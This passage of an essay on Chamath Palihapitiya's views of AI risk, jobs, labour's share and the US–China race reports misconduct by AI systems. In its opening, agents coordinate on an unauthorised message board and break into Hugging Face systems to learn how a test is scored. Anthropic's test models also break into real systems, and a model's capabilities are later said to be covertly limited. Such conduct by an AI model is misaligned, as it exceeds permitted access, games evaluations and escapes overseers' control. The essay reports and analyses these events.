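The break-in at Hugging Face came two months after the interview. METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

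This resembles the bug-fixing case on a larger scale. The agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how to get a better grade. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Between July and September, another lab, Anthropic, disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

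None of this comes close to human extinction. As far as METR could tell, the agents were not trying to hurt anyone or seize power. The loss of control was also temporary, whereas existential risk is about losing control for good. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched can accept every fact in METR's account.

But the episode does answer one common objection, that an AI would need a grand or hostile ambition to be dangerous. These agents' goal was only a grade, yet coordinating out of sight and getting into computers they weren't supposed to use still helped them pursue it. Such access helps with almost any goal. The disagreement is about what happens when a much more capable system behaves the same way, and a test in 2026 can't settle that. In its October review of Anthropic, METR judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards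 or alignment training. If that is right, the review becomes less reassuring as the models improve.

Palihapitiya objected to how he expected people to use the facts in Patel's article, though he did not dispute the facts themselves. But the argument he attributed to those people is reasonable. OpenAI ran these agents on its own systems, with staff and software to supervise them, and still failed to keep them under control. A downloaded model may run with no supervision at all.

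He could answer that the trouble supports openness because it happened inside a closed lab, where outsiders could not see it. That argument would justify giving investigators such as METR more access. It makes a weaker case for open weights, because publishing a model's parameters would not have revealed a message board on OpenAI's computers. The clampdown he predicted had not stopped companies from releasing open models by the end of the year. Amazon released one on 1 December.

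## AI as an economic and competitive technology

When he is not discussing existential risk, Palihapitiya talks about AI much as he might about electricity or the railways, asking what work it will leave for people, who will profit from it and which country will lead.

### Jobs and labour's share

Palihapitiya told Dan Primack of Axios in June 2026 that an AI job apocalypse may make for an "incredible headline", but he thinks the idea ignores history and that new technology changes what people do without making them irrelevant. Primack imagined a robot that could do a plumber's job, and Palihapitiya asked who would run the plumbing business, or the robotics company. He said earlier technologies had let people fit more tasks into a day, and he expected the trend to continue until "35 things now goes to 300 things over the next thousand years". When Primack said he worried less about his own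 job than about his 15-year-old daughter's generation, Palihapitiya asked whether he really thought she would be unemployed and a ward of the state.

A month earlier he had given Joe Rogan a gloomier account. Over the last 40 years, he said, capital had come to take "all of the upside" while labour got less and less, according to summaries.pages.dev. Technology lets owners make more money without hiring many people, and the tax system then favours them. By his figures, someone who earns $1 million in wages in a state like California pays about half of it in tax, an investor with $1 million in capital gains pays about half as much, and a teacher on $80,000 pays 40%. (The teacher's figure looks too high. Income and payroll taxes take roughly a quarter of that salary from a single Californian.)

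He wanted to tax companies more and wages less, and to let companies reduce their tax bills by building hospitals or universities. Shortform's summary reports that he also favoured a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) funded directly by companies. It is the only source for this, and it describes the payment as part of a future in which "traditional jobs may largely disappear".

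Most of this is compatible with what he told Axios, because people can keep their jobs while labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If AI raises output to 150 and wages to 66, everyone can have a job and a raise, but workers' share falls from 60% to 44%. Someone who expects this could dismiss the job apocalypse and still want to tax companies more.

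The basic income is harder to reconcile with his other views. The case for it is strongest if many people can't earn a living, and he told Primack that wouldn't happen. Perhaps he was describing the distant future to Rogan and the near future to Axios, but he gave the thousand-year forecast to Axios.

Progress over a thousand years also doesn't help a 15-year-old if the gains come too late in their working life. The "patterns of the past" that Palihapitiya appeals to include such a delay. The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Wages eventually caught up, but some people spent most of their working lives waiting.

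### The labour market in late 2026

So far, American job figures support his view. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

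The count could be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out people who applied for first jobs that no longer existed. Goldman Sachs also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, but many of those jobs will end once the data centres are built.

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December. That put 2026 on track to be the first year with labour's share below half since records began in 1929. Palihapitiya described this squeeze to Rogan, but the figure does not show that AI caused it, and he says the trend is 40 years old.

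If AI were about to make people unnecessary, software should be among the first fields to show it. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. This is probably because people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

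This supports Palihapitiya's view that work moves rather than disappears, but it should not reassure programmers much. A firm whose staff write nearly three times as much code but ship only 30% more software may decide it has too many programmers, and AI could also take over much of the checking.

### Why he tells companies not to depend on one model

Palihapitiya thinks a company that relies on a single model maker takes on business risk from that supplier's refusals and policies. In March 2026 he drew this lesson from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had objected to terms that would have let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limited defence contractors' use of its products, as Fortune (2026) reported. This created a problem for contractors that had built their software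 on Claude, even though they had no part in the dispute.

Palihapitiya's next example was a test on 17 May, when he gave the same stock-screening request to four AI systems. Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT completed it and Claude refused, according to *Can Claude Stay in the AI Race?* (Liyanage, 2026). One refusal is weak evidence about a model, and Anthropic's customers did not seem deterred. Liyanage also reports that the company's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion in late 2025 to $30 billion by April.

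Better evidence for his advice emerged in June. The journalist Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had covertly limited how well its new model could help with AI research, and backed down after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. Customers who unknowingly get weakened answers may blame their own work instead of switching suppliers, as they could after an open refusal. When export controls took Anthropic's two best models offline days later, any business with a second supplier could carry on.

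Palihapitiya is himself an AI customer with an interest in lowering his costs. He said in March that AI costs at his startup, 8090, had more than tripled since November 2025 and could reach $10 million a year (Gairola, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya Says AI Costs At Startup 8090 Could Hit $10 Million*).

The advice is sensible for any one company, but when everyone follows it, customers who switch after a refusal reward the supplier that agreed to the request. This does harm if the first supplier had a good reason to refuse, which it wouldn't for a stock screen, and the customer may not be able to tell the difference or may not care.

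### The contest with China

In his 2024 annual letter, published on Social Capital's site in June 2025, Palihapitiya called AI America's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. He added, "Not because we are behind, but because we could fall behind." He wrote that China had caught up with America in language models by the end of 2024 and had developed nearly a third of the best ones. America led in advanced chips and China in electricity, and he expected the country that combined the two to gain the advantage. He thought America's economy and military increasingly depended on leading in AI.

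China has stayed close to the lead in AI. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

In his next letter, in April 2026, he described a "bipolar world". He argued that only the United States and China could afford to build the most capable AI, so most other countries would have to rent it from one of them. Countries that controlled something scarce, such as Australia with its minerals or the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, could bargain for better terms. In 2019 he had wanted to break up Big Tech's monopolies, but now those companies were paying for the data centres America needed, and he wrote that trust-busting and winning the AI race "may be incompatible goals".

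Palihapitiya thought the AI rivalry between America and China could end without war. He wrote in the Social Capital letter that "the race to intelligence is the race to peace". His argument comes from poker, where no opponent can exploit a perfectly balanced strategy. When both players use one, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. He argued that once both countries have powerful AI and secure supplies, neither can pressure the other, so neither has a reason to fight.

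A Nash equilibrium does not have to be peaceful, though. Two countries that keep building weapons because each fears the other are also in one. Reaching an equilibrium could be dangerous too, since a country that expects its rival to become invulnerable has a reason to act first. Palihapitiya partly concedes this, writing that the United States may escalate to improve its position before any deal. His two letters are also in tension, since he argues in the first that America needs to lead and in the second that peace depends on neither side being able to dominate the other.

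### What he owns

Palihapitiya has a financial stake in much of this. 8090, the AI company he runs as chief executive, raised $135 million in June 2026 in a round led by Salesforce Ventures. Its main product, Software Factory, uses AI to help companies modernise old programs and create new ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI software development startup 8090 nabs $135M funding round* (2026). *Why we raised our Series A* (Palihapitiya, 2026) lists the United States government among the customers, and Craft Ventures, The Production Board and LAUNCH among the investors. These are the firms of Sacks, Friedberg and Calacanis, who argue with him about AI on the podcast and now have a stake in his company.

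Palihapitiya's investment in Groq paid off when Nvidia licensed the company's technology for $20 billion. He told Diamandis that he had assembled nearly six gigawatts of power projects, which would match the output of about six large nuclear reactors. Alex cautions that the figure covers "opportunities or assets" and does not mean the power stations exist. On 1 November, Palihapitiya posted that power was "THE binding constraint" in AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026).

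He sometimes mixes analysis with selling. In July 2025 he complained on X that AI had disappointed large companies that year and offered Software Factory as the reliable alternative, according to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Slams AI Agent Hype As 'Year Of Letdowns'*. In the funding announcement he wrote that AI "can be the grand equalizer", a belief that suits his interests because he sells AI. His proposals for higher taxes on companies, by contrast, would probably cost him money, which is some reason to think he means them.

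### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case for seeing AI in economic terms. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions can stay in control of AI and that its effects will spread over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

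Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing better AI methods from turning them into products, and both of these from adoption. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. When factories first got electric motors, many owners just replaced the old steam engine with one and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors at each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people. They think a growing share of human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

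This supplies the mechanism missing from Palihapitiya's historical argument in the Axios interview. It fits both the gap between coding and software releases and the wider economy. AI's abilities improved sharply in 2026, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American output per hour was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

The argument is weaker for the frontier labs, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for a hospital or a bank to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor also trust regulation more than Palihapitiya now seems to. They accept that companies often cut corners on safety when they compete, but think governments can stop this with rules for each industry, as they did in food and aviation.

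### Two firms and a delay

One response from safety researchers to the economic view is that competition rewards speed over caution. The responses discussed here address the view in general and do not mention Palihapitiya.

Suppose two rival firms have each finished a new model, and testing it properly would take three months. If both release at the same time, now or later, each makes $5 billion. If one releases now while the other tests, the early firm makes $7 billion and the late one $3 billion. Either firm's profit therefore depends on what both of them do:

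| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| **Firm releases now** | $7 billion | $5 billion |

A firm earns $2 billion more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release now. Each makes $5 billion, the same as if both had tested.

Suppose each untested model has a 5% chance of doing $60 billion of damage to outsiders, perhaps by breaking into payment systems. That damage averages $3 billion per model, but the table leaves it out because it is an externality, a cost the firms don't pay. If courts made each firm pay for its damage, skipping the tests would gain it $2 billion and cost it $3 billion on average, so both would test. But a firm with only $20 billion can't pay $60 billion. Its average penalty is then $1 billion, less than the $2 billion gain, so it releases the model untested. Liability would also fail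 after a catastrophe large enough to leave nobody to sue.

Real firms have other reasons to be careful. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition. If models are interchangeable, as Palihapitiya believes, customers can switch easily, so a firm that delays will lose sales quickly but can also win them back quickly.

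In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a more general version, a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely. The race in their model also ends in a Nash equilibrium, but a dangerous one. If the model is right, calling AI a Sputnik moment could add to the risk, because it encourages each country to see the other's success as its own defeat. No court can hold two superpowers liable for the damage they do, either. According to summaries.pages.dev, someone in the Rogan interview made the similar point that rivalry and status games stop the top AI companies from cooperating on safety, but the site doesn't say who was speaking.

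### Losing influence without a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, describes a slower danger that requires neither an AI that seizes power nor an accident. The argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, quit or refuse to cooperate.

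If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that influence shrinks. A company that keeps its human staff out of kindness loses business to one that doesn't. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about its citizens and more reason to please those companies. The companies can then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Each step may look like ordinary economic progress, but Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to influence their future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had planned it.

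Palihapitiya accepts the first step of this argument, that technology lets capital do without labour, but his remedy might worsen the problems the rest of it describes. He told Rogan that 300 companies would be better placed than 300 million individuals to hold the government to account for how it spends a trillion dollars. He is probably right, since a few large taxpayers are easier to organise and harder to ignore. But under his plan people would depend on those same companies for their income, and perhaps for their hospitals. If the companies later decided to pay less, people without jobs could not threaten to strike. They could still vote, but their government would rely on the companies for its money.

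The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, and the 2026 job figures are far from showing that. It may also underrate political institutions. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they benefit from elections in most rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else to work. Oil states are a closer comparison because their governments can fund themselves from a resource instead of their citizens' labour, and many are autocracies. Norway remained a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil.
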